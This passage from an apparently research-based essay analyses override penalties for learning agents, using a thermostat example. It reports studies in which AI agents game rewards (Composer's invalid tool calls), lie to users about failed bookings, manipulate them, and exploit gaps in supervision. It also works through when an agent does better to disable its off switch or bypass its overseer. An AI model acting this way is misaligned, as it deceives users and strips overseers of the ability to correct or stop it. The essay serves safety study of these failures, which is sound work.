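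A complete chain in the graph means that an incentive is possible, but as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish whether the incentive exists for a particular set of numbers or how strong it is. Without a complete chain, the controller has no incentive to limit overrides, but it may still limit them as a side effect. For example, a controller that dims the hall lights to save electricity may leave the occupant unable to find the dial, even if its reward signal doesn't penalise overrides.

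Training may not produce such behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would increase the learner's reward, *revealed* if the learner would come to perform it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does. The incentive to use the lock can be present for years without the controller pursuing it. If the controller explores on one decision in twenty and then picks at random among ten actions, it tries the lock about once in 200 decisions. It must then connect the lock with a drop in overrides from about one evening in six to one in 25, which takes weeks to show. The controller is less likely to discover by accident how to discourage the occupant. If that takes three reversals in a row, each with a one in 200 chance, the full sequence comes up about once in eight million tries.

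Large models miss opportunities for the same reason. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training tends to produce, suggests that many current language models probably finish training without trying certain exploits that would have earned them more reward. Training in simulation can also prevent a controller from learning the behaviour, as with Korkusuz's simulated occupant, who could not be discouraged. But a controller that plans with a model of its occupant doesn't have to discover the sequence by chance. If the model predicts that she will give up after three reversals, the controller can calculate the gain before trying any.

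The horizon can come from a discount factor or from the length of a training episode, the period over which the agent collects reward before training restarts. Without discounting, the lock makes up for its initial loss of reward after nine evenings and overtakes better heating after seventeen. A controller trained in one-week episodes would therefore leave the lock alone, while one trained in winter-long episodes would use it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats episode length as central to a much larger risk, an AI disempowering people to secure its reward. A system rewarded after one short task has little time to do that, while one that treats its entire deployment as a single episode has much more. The essay also suggests that an agent concerned only with the return on its current action would be safer, because a single action is hardly ever enough to take over. This reasoning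 is less reassuring for overrides, since an agent can turn on a lock with one action.

Setting the discount factor to zero, as Mozer did for ACHE's lighting, does not reliably stop an agent from giving up immediate reward for later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by one point. Cooperating is an investment, like the lock, so an agent with a discount factor of zero should never do it. A simple learning algorithm behaved as expected, but Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and 10 per cent exploration kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs.

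The failure comes from averaging. An agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so each action's average reward includes the delayed effect of the previous step. The same could happen to a thermostat that decides every evening whether to lock the dial for the next one, losing 0.05 points each time it does. During a steady run of locking, it loses an average of 0.09 points an evening, 0.04 from penalties and 0.05 from locking. During a steady run without locking, it loses an average of 0.16. If the controller doesn't record whether the dial was already locked, locking therefore has the better average, even though it loses 0.05 points more on any single evening.

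Selecting among several learners can also lengthen the horizon. When Krueger and colleagues trained a population of short-sighted agents and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the agents often learned to cooperate. A manufacturer might similarly compare thousands of thermostats and send every customer the software from the homes with the fewest overrides. If occupants in a few of those homes gave up overriding, the manufacturer may spread the behaviour that discouraged them, even if no individual thermostat optimises beyond the current evening.

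Finally, other reward terms can outweigh what the controller gains by preventing overrides. If the designer could detect discomfort and deducted half a point for each uncomfortable evening that the occupant didn't correct, the lock would gain the controller only 0.14 points and better heating about 1.43. With a deduction of one point or more, the lock could never increase the controller's reward, because each override it prevented would add a discomfort penalty at least as large as the override penalty it avoided. The designer would, however, need a measure of discomfort that doesn't rely on overrides.

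A reward for finishing a task gives weaker protection. The small penalty that Iavorskaia and colleagues use shouldn't lead their robot to abandon its task, but the task reward discourages the robot from limiting the operator only where her help makes success more likely. A robot that could finish the task and also keep her from stepping in would earn the reward and avoid the penalty. Iavorskaia and colleagues also cap the number of overrides that are penalised. If the cap is two and the robot expects five overrides in an attempt, preventing up to three doesn't reduce its penalty, so it gains only by preventing at least four.

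### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

All of this describes what would earn the controller more reward, but some researchers think it is a mistake to treat a trained agent as something that tries to get reward at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. This process does not require the robot to value the button. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care about food, friends and children rather than the number of copies of their genes.

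Turner thinks that theorems proving a learner will find the policy with the most reward don't settle whether it will do so in practice, because they assume the learner tries everything. A person who has never tried an addictive drug can understand that it would be rewarding and avoid it for that reason.

This is a good argument against assuming that every learning thermostat has the goal of minimising overrides, but a much weaker argument that the thermostat won't use the lock. If it turns on the lock while exploring and penalties then become rarer, training strengthens the tendency to turn on the lock, by the same process Turner describes. The thermostat doesn't need a concept of a penalty to learn this, just as it doesn't need one to learn to heat the bathroom at seven. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' work,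 makes the same distinction for language models: a model can learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit without reasoning about what earns reward.

Turner's objection applies more strongly to tampering with the reward itself. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) discusses agents that short-circuit their reward signal, which for the thermostat would mean resetting the counter that records overrides. A controller that never touched the counter during training has no habit of resetting it, and would need something like a goal of having a low count. The lock leaves the counter accurate, because it avoids penalties by preventing overrides.

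In a comment on Turner's essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training would tend to favour agents that choose actions this way. Steven Byrnes answered that an agent might come to value the task early on, while task and reward still coincided, and then avoid experiences that would change what it valued. Christiano thought this could work only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

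An override penalty fails to track an occupant's comfort whenever she leaves an unwelcome setting alone. Training therefore keeps supplying examples in which attending to overrides earns more reward than attending to comfort. These examples would soon start to change the behaviour of a thermostat that had first learned to keep people warm.

The best evidence on whether training produces agents that pursue reward comes from language models. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy was then tested on a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish without it. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke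 its promise 87 per cent of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

Reinforcement learning therefore made this model much more responsive to what it believed would earn reward, which counts against Turner's prediction. But the versions tested had received no safety training, and a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in the essay that he had not analysed that case. A thermostat has no such prior training, so we can infer little about thermostats from this result, and more about what might happen if somebody trained a language-model agent with an override penalty.

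According to *The behavioral selection model*, several kinds of motive can produce equally well-rewarded behaviour in training: a desire for reward, another long-term goal that earning reward serves, or a bundle of separate habits. These motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the manufacturer dropped the penalty and the controller learned of it, a controller that pursued reward would no longer have a reason to lock the dial, while one with a habit of locking it would continue until further training removed the habit. If the manufacturer instead let occupants change the temperature from their phones, the controller that pursued reward would have a reason to look for a way to block the phones, while the one with the habit would just keep locking the dial.

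## Experiments with agents trained to avoid intervention

The main attraction of an override penalty is that noticing a robot is about to make a mistake is often easier than specifying what it should do instead. In several experiments, agents learned a task from such a penalty with little or no other feedback. In nearly all of these experiments, the agent could not change the supervisor's ability to override it, but some agents still learned to avoid overrides without doing the task.

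### Blocking and penalties in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, supervised agents that were learning to play three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame and blocked any action that would cause an outcome the team had defined as catastrophic. These outcomes were letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. A classifier trained on the researcher's decisions, called the Blocker, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play.

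In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents played well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in the rest of the game, so a catastrophe could never raise its total reward. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped completely. In Pong this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it no longer received examples of what happened there, and the probability its network gave to the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. It had to repeat the mistake from time to time to relearn to avoid it. A controller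 that learns only from overrides could have the same difficulty, because the better it gets at avoiding them, the fewer examples it receives of what to avoid.

Supervision also takes longer as the agent improves, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophes. In Pong, the supervisor needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe in one observation out of 166, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts, so supervision took a little over four hours. If the agent had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations from the start, collecting those examples would have taken 110 days.

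In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker failed. The game's second level takes a long time to master, so an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not detect the danger. The agent then died almost as often as an unsupervised one. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

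Of the experiments with an explicit penalty, this one comes closest to an agent escaping its overseer. The agent lost reward for each blocked action and ended up in a place where the overseer didn't notice that it should step in. But the agent found this gap in supervision rather than creating it. It would also have gained from the gap without any penalty, because replaying the level earned extra points.

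### Learning from the moment of intervention

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, has no task reward, only the −1 for a step that leads to an intervention, so what the robot learns depends on when the supervisor steps in. Luo and colleagues modelled her decision like this:

P(intervention) = β if Q(s, aʰ) > Q(s, aʳ) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here aʳ is the robot's action, aʰ is the action the supervisor would take, and Q is her estimate of how good each one is. Her tolerance is δ, and β is close to 1. Suppose β is 0.95, she values her own action at 10, and her tolerance is 2. She then intervenes with a probability of 95 per cent if she values the robot's action at 7, and 5 per cent if she values it at 9.

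In this model, the policy by which the supervisor judges the robot can be better than the one by which she steers it. A passenger can tell that a driver is too close to the kerb without being able to drive. Luo and colleagues used this difference to derive a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min[ V(best) − V(judge), V(best) − V(steer) ] + δε/(1 − γ).

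Each V is the expected return of a policy on the true task. "Judge" is the policy behind the supervisor's evaluations, and "steer" is the policy she follows when she takes over. The number ε is the larger of the rates at which the learned policy acts differently from each of these two. For DAgger, a family of methods that train the robot to copy the supervisor's corrections, the corresponding limit contains only the shortfall of her steering.

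Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the best policy is worth 90. The supervisor's steering is worth 25, but she judges the robot against a policy worth 85. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 0.05/0.01 = 5. RLIF then falls short of the best policy by at most 5 + 5 = 10 points, while the bound for copying her corrections is 65 + 5 = 70. A more tolerant supervisor weakens the guarantee, because at δ = 5 the last term alone is 50.

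The experiments fit this analysis. In one simulated task, a robotic hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. With an expert who scored only about 10 per cent of the reference, RLIF reached 64 on a scale where the reference is 100, while HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over at will, reached 29. When the expert intervened at random moments, RLIF reached only 28, so most of the useful information came from the timing of the interventions. On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds.

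These are good results for a signal that contains no description of the task, and variants of it are still used, as in the 2026 robot-arm experiments of Iavorskaia and colleagues. But the guarantee assumes that β and δ are constant, meaning that nothing the robot does can make the supervisor more tolerant or less likely to notice a mistake. It therefore does not cover a controller that can prevent overrides, such as a thermostat that can lock its dial.

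### When people step in

Real supervisors only partly follow such a rule. For *Q-OIL*, eight people with experience of operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled. Depending on the case, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. This supports Luo and colleagues' decision to learn from when people intervene rather than rely on their corrections. That approach may have a weakness, though, because someone who watches for stalls may be slow to stop a robot that is moving quickly in the wrong direction.

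*MILE* models a supervisor who has to decide before she sees the robot's next action. She compares her own action with what she expects the robot to do, and she also considers the effort of intervening, c:

P(intervention) = Φ( Q(s, aʰ) − E[Q(s, aʳ)] − c ).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If her action is one point better than what she expects from the robot and intervening takes no effort, she intervenes 84 per cent of the time. If the effort rises to 2, the probability falls to 16 per cent, although the robot behaves no better. It also falls to 16 per cent if intervening still takes no effort but she comes to believe that the robot's action will be one point better than hers.

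A robot could therefore avoid interventions by making them harder or by appearing more competent than it is. The robot in the *MILE* experiments could not make interventions harder, because the researchers set the value of c themselves to keep interventions below 30 per cent of the time. In the same experiments, RLIF was unreliable with very little data, such as the interventions from about 15 attempts.

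### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

Even a supervisor whom the robot cannot influence may leave it several ways to avoid interventions. Pronovost and colleagues analysed this by describing each policy through a table of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in state s, and d(s, a) is the frequency in the table, the intervention rate is

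I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a).

The possible tables form a many-sided solid in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. Because the intervention rate I is linear, the tables that minimise it make up one corner, edge or side of the solid. Pronovost and colleagues call this part the minimal-intervention face.

If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot departs from the single best action, only the best policy avoids intervention. If she steps in only to prevent one particular mistake, every policy that avoids that mistake also avoids intervention, including many that never attempt the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative her interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that avoid intervention. The smaller this difference, the more informative her interventions are about the task. For example, suppose an occupant likes 21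 degrees. If she overrides any setting below 20 or above 22, the thermostat can avoid overrides only by staying close to 21. If she overrides only settings below 16 or above 26, a constant 16 degrees avoids overrides as well as 21 does.

RLIF has no good way to choose between the policies on the face. Its learning algorithm includes a small bonus for varied behaviour, and this bonus is its only basis for choosing among policies without interventions. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing can work for every task. If a face contains more than one policy, then whichever one the method picks, another policy on the face is better for some task, so choosing well requires additional information.

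Researchers tested RLIF, a method that trains agents to avoid intervention, in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft has to land on a marked area. In one version, the simulated supervisor intervened if the craft descended too quickly near the ground, and the agent learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. In another simulation, RLIF was supposed to teach a two-legged robot called Half Cheetah to run, but the robot bounced up and down and moved forward slowly. Both agents found behaviour that the supervisor would not stop, without interfering with the supervisor.

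### Staying close to an earlier policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* or RIFT, takes the missing information from a policy the robot already has, usually one it learned by imitating demonstrations. RIFT looks for the policy π with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D[π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)] ).

The first term is the intervention penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much the new policy's action probabilities in a state differ from those of the earlier policy π₀, and ω sets the weight of this difference. The robot therefore changes its behaviour where doing so prevents interventions, and otherwise behaves roughly as before.

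In Lunar Lander, where ω was 0.001, RIFT landed successfully in 99 per cent of attempts and RLIF in 62 per cent. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, RIFT's success rate was still 99 per cent, while RLIF's dropped to 1 per cent. RIFT's success rate fell to 61 per cent, about the same as RLIF's, when false alarms were so frequent that they would have interrupted 99 per cent of flawless landings.

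RIFT also worked when the supervisor missed most of what she was supposed to stop. Even when she failed to intervene on 99 per cent of the steps that called for it, the robot landed 95 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent with RLIF. This is encouraging, but she missed every kind of mistake equally often, so the robot couldn't gain by choosing the mistakes she was worst at noticing. The result may not hold for a controller that can make her miss more, or that learns where she isn't looking.

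RIFT depends heavily on the earlier policy. When Pronovost and colleagues built that policy from the intervention signal alone, it succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. The results also depend on which errors the supervisor responds to. When the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal motion or position, the failures under RIFT were crashes into the ground, which those interventions did nothing to prevent. The policy could still learn behaviour that the demonstrations had not shown. When the supervisor intervened at descent speeds that the expert itself had used, the craft learned to approach more slowly, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

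All the supervisors in these experiments were computer programs. Pronovost and colleagues explain that it is difficult to control precisely when human subjects intervene, and they leave tests with people to future work.

A penalty for departing from an earlier policy only weakly discourages the thermostat controller from using the keypad lock. Suppose the earlier policy would turn the lock on with a probability of one in a million on any given evening. Changing this to certainty incurs a penalty of ω × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8ω. At ω = 0.001, the penalty is 0.014 points, while the lock gains the controller 1.28 points. The weight ω would have to be more than 90 times larger for the penalty to match the gain, and would then also hold the controller closer to the faults of its old heating schedule. If the earlier policy gave the lock a probability of exactly zero, the penalty would be infinite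 and the controller would never use it, but the theory behind RIFT assumes that every action has a nonzero probability.

Pronovost and colleagues also found that an agent can learn to avoid interventions even when they carry no penalty. In one set of runs, they set the intervention penalty to zero, so the lander should have kept its earlier behaviour. But the training software ended the episode at each intervention, so the lander lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. It learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. The same loss of future reward kept Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot indoors, but here it came from an implementation choice in the training software. The researchers fixed this by still stopping the attempt but letting the learning rule count V(s′), the estimated value of the state that would have come next. This changes the target of each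 update from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 after an intervention and 0 otherwise.

### A coding agent trained on its users' responses

Software companies collect this kind of feedback on a much larger scale than robotics laboratories. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding agent Composer on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that turns these responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

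During this training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative feedback, one of which was to issue invalid tool calls. Composer has to issue a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

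The other method was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Good programmers also ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to favour editing again, however many questions Composer asked. Jackson and colleagues report that editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing.

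These penalties target unwelcome output, so they are only partly analogous to override penalties. Composer's questions left the user with at least as much control as before, and resemble the behaviour of the lander that stayed away from the ground. The broken tool calls are more like the case of a thermostat whose manufacturer discards the data from any evening with a sensor fault. If the thermostat can trigger a fault on evenings when it predicts an override, it avoids the penalty even though the occupant is just as cold and turns the dial just as often.

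Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model serves real users than when it is tested on a benchmark, because people trying to get work done complain when the model fails them, and their complaints expose its attempts to exploit the reward. This is reasonable for failures that users can see. But users may also keep an edit because they haven't noticed an error in it, so a higher rate of kept edits doesn't necessarily mean that Composer has improved.

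### Language models that influence their users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is a controlled study of what happens when the user can't see the failure. The researchers repeatedly trained language models on conversations that simulated users had rated especially well or badly. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. The same model also played the users, though OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one scenario.

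In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when they heard about the error. After training, the model often told users the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip or carried on as if it had never attempted a booking.

Like the thermostat's false display, the lie keeps the user from knowing that there is anything to complain about. These conversations lasted only two turns, so the model did not need to plan far ahead to benefit from the lie.

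Another scenario gave the model an incentive to change what the user did. The user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if she tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic, but the model's ratings depended on events it had influenced. A thermostat penalised for overrides can likewise increase its reward by discouraging its occupant from making them.

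In the next experiment, which used conversations modelled on therapy, only a minority of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful wishes. Even when this minority was just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. Similarly, if a thermostat controller undid changes only for the few occupants who give up easily, the average number of overrides across all homes would hardly change, and the manufacturer could miss the problem.

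To prevent this behaviour, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. In the booking scenario, the model no longer learned to lie, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, yet it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

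These results come from simulated users and from models that were small even when the study appeared, although similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The results are also weak evidence about slower strategies, such as wearing a person down over weeks. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable for the harmful behaviour to increase much.

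In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators judged a model's answers to questions and its computer programs. Training on an imperfect reward made the model better at persuading them that its wrong answers were right. The researchers also trained a version that earned reward only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. The evaluators' approval and their acceptance of wrong answers rose much less with this version. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and the evaluators often said they were unsure. Most of the misleading behaviour therefore came from the error in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

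In both studies, people rated the model but could not take control from it. The same behaviour could also reduce overrides, because a person who doesn't know that something has gone wrong has little reason to override a controller or give it a bad rating.

### Agents that can affect their supervisor

Existing experiments show that agents find unintended ways to avoid overrides and bad ratings, including by misleading people. No published experiment appears to have both penalised an agent explicitly for each override and let it reduce the supervisor's ability to act, so the existing results do not show how readily an agent trained on an override penalty would disable the override itself.

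Some simulations let the agent disable the human override, but its only reason to do so is the reward it loses when a person interrupts. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent on a small grid earns 10 points for each step it spends in its work area and loses one for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walks around the grid and sometimes presses a button that sends the agent away from its work. The agent can go to the button and disable it permanently. Each step away from work leaves the agent 11 points worse off than staying, so a trip of ten steps to the button and back leaves it 110 points worse off. If every interruption keeps the agent away for ten steps, the trip breaks even once it has prevented one interruption, and each further one it prevents is a net gain of 110 points. Adding an override penalty of one point would hardly affect this calculation.

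*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, includes a similar choice. The direct route to the goal crosses a square where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted for the rest of the episode. A longer route crosses a button that removes this risk, and the policy with the highest reward uses the button. In a version of this test from *Parenting* (2019), an agent rewarded for speed learns to press the button. The researchers trained another agent on a person's choices between clips of its behaviour, and it never pressed the button in 100 trials. This worked because the person would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. The person has to see the agent press the button and understand what the button does, which is harder for the occupant of a house than for someone looking at a small grid.

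Other researchers have built robots that change how often people intervene by changing how much people trust them. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) models a supervisor who watches less as her trust grows. At first, the robot follows plans she expects, even if they are less efficient. Later, it can use more efficient plans that she might otherwise have stopped because she did not understand them. This benefits everyone if the robot is right about the task, as the model assumes, but if the robot is wrong, the supervisor has stopped watching when she would have been most useful.

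A robot can also use a person's trust to increase their involvement. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), participants and a robot balanced a pendulum together, and the robot earned extra reward when the person did more of the balancing. A robot that reasoned about the person's trust unbalanced the pendulum on purpose, and the participants became more involved.

The clearest evidence that a robot can reduce real people's interventions comes from a table-clearing task in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018). The robot earned one point for removing a plastic bottle, two for a can of fish and three for a wine glass, and nothing if a person stepped in and moved the object instead. There was no explicit penalty for interventions, but the robot missed out on three points when a person moved the glass. A robot that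 ignored trust went for the glass first, and many people stopped it. A second robot, which planned with a model of trust based on data from 222 people, started with the bottles because people don't mind if a robot drops them.

In an online version with 201 participants, people who worked with the trust-building robot intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass. With a real robot and 20 participants, interventions stopped on the can and fell by 71 per cent on the glass. The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so the interventions it prevented were unnecessary, and the team scored more without them.

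Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Success earned three points and a drop lost nine, so letting it try was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while an intervention was worth zero. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately fumbled the bottles so that she would step in before it reached the glass. With an override penalty of one point, an intervention would still have been 6.8 points better than the attempt. Under the reward signal of Luo and colleagues, however, a broken glass carries no penalty unless someone intervenes. The same planner would then do best to build her trust with the bottles and reach for the glass last, no matter how likely it was to drop it.

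## How a penalty changes the off-switch problem

The simulated robot that was likely to drop the wine glass had good reason to let people stop it, because a broken glass reduced its reward more than an intervention did. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extends this comparison to any machine that works for a person but is unsure what she wants. In their game, the machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but a large enough override penalty gives it a reason to disable the switch.

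### The game without a penalty

A robot can take an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, which may be negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It acts without giving her a chance to object, for example by disabling its off switch first. She gets U.
2. It switches itself off. She gets 0.
3. It defers, which means that it tells her what it plans to do and waits. She can switch it off, for a value of 0, or let it go ahead, for a value of U.

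The robot's objective is her utility, and a rational person stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −5 with a probability of 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0, and the other two options are worth

acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7,

deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is worth one point more because it prevents a loss of five points one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. With these payoffs, a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan still gains 0.05 points by deferring.

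The robot gains by deferring only because her decision depends on U. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 3.5 points, and the robot would do better to act.

The proof assumes that the person makes no mistakes and knows everything relevant that the robot knows. It also assumes that the robot's probabilities are accurate, that asking does not itself reduce the payoff, that the game lasts one round, and that the robot can learn about U only from her use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is a limitation, since a robot with another way to learn U might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself.

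### Adding an override penalty

In the original game, the robot loses only the value of the action when the person stops it. Suppose a designer also subtracts c points from the robot's objective each time the person stops it. The penalty does not change her own payoff, so she still stops the robot whenever U is negative. Deferring is now worth 8 − 0.2c to the robot, while acting is still worth 7. The two are equal at c = 5, and above that the robot does better to act without her.

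Subtracting one value from the other gives the general condition:

value of deferring − value of acting = P(U < 0) × (E[−U | U < 0] − c).

Here P(U < 0) is the probability that the action is harmful, and E[−U | U < 0] is the average harm that the human prevents by stopping the robot. Deferring is better than acting only if this average exceeds c.

The probability of harm multiplies the whole right-hand side, so it does not affect where the preference reverses. Without a penalty, a higher probability of harm gives the robot more reason to ask before it acts. Once c exceeds the average harm, a higher probability gives the robot more reason to bypass the person, as with the thermostat and its lock. At c = 6, bypassing her gains the robot 0.2 points if the action is harmful one time in five, and 0.4 points if it is harmful two times in five.

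The average harm can also be low when a rare outcome is disastrous. If the action has a 19 per cent chance of causing her a loss of 1 point and a 1 per cent chance of causing her a loss of 81, the average loss in the cases where it harms her is again 5. A robot with a penalty of 6 would skip the check that could have prevented the loss of 81.

When the action is more likely to be bad than good, the penalty can make the robot too cautious instead. Suppose U is +10 with a probability of 0.2 and −5 with a probability of 0.8. Acting is worth −2, deferring is worth 2 − 0.8c, and switching off is worth 0, so if c is above 2.5, the robot switches itself off without proposing anything. The person then misses the one proposal in five that she would have accepted.

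Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal, whatever it is, has a reason to make an override less likely, because an override might prevent it from reaching that goal. An agent that is unsure of its goal can prefer to defer, since an override may correct it. An override penalty combines the two cases, because the agent may be unsure about everything the person values and still be certain that each override subtracts c points from its reward.

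Clark also points out that an agent that cares about human welfare has a reason not to destroy people, but may still have one to make them less likely to use an override, since doing so need not hurt anyone. The same applies to a robot penalised for being overridden, which could leave the switch intact and bypass the person by describing its plan misleadingly.

A designer might try to offset the penalty by making the robot more uncertain. Raising its estimate of the probability of harm would not be enough, so the robot would have to expect worse harms than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the person, and that this value falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

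### The real cost of interrupting someone

If reading the robot's request takes time and attention worth k points to the person, the robot's objective should subtract k, because its objective is her utility. She loses those k points whether or not she stops the robot, so deferring is worth 8 − k, and the robot should ask only if k is less than 1. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on the assumptions behind the off-switch game, gives the example of a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion.

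*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a simulated robot that learned when to ask for oversight. The robot had already learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. A simulated overseer could recognise lava but had no information about the route, and it could replace the robot's move with a random safe one. The robot and the overseer shared a reward, losing 50 points for an unsafe move, 0.1 for each request and 0.1 for each check by the overseer. On any single step, a request and a check together lose 0.2 points, so they are worthwhile once the chance of an unsafe move exceeds 0.4 per cent. After training, the robot asked for oversight on about 28 per cent of steps and no longer entered the lava.

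This overseer could intervene only when the robot asked, so the experiment does not show whether the robot would have disabled an off switch. The off-switch game does not distinguish acting without asking from disabling the switch either, because its first option covers both. A real downside to human intervention can justify acting without asking, but not necessarily disabling the switch.

Suppose the robot acts without asking but leaves the switch working. If the action is harmful, the person notices in time on half of the occasions, and stopping the robot takes effort worth 2 points. The expected value is

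7 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 7.3,

compared with 7 if the robot disables the switch. If stopping it took effort worth 6 points, she would leave it alone and accept the loss of 5, and the value would be 7 either way. Because she takes her own effort into account, a working switch never makes the expected result worse.

A designer's penalty of 6 points has a different effect, because she does not pay it. If stopping the robot takes her no effort, she stops it whenever she notices harm, and the robot's expected score is

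7 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (5 − 6) = 6.9.

Disabling the switch raises the score to 7. A real cost could justify removing the switch only if keeping it available was itself expensive or people were likely to misuse it.

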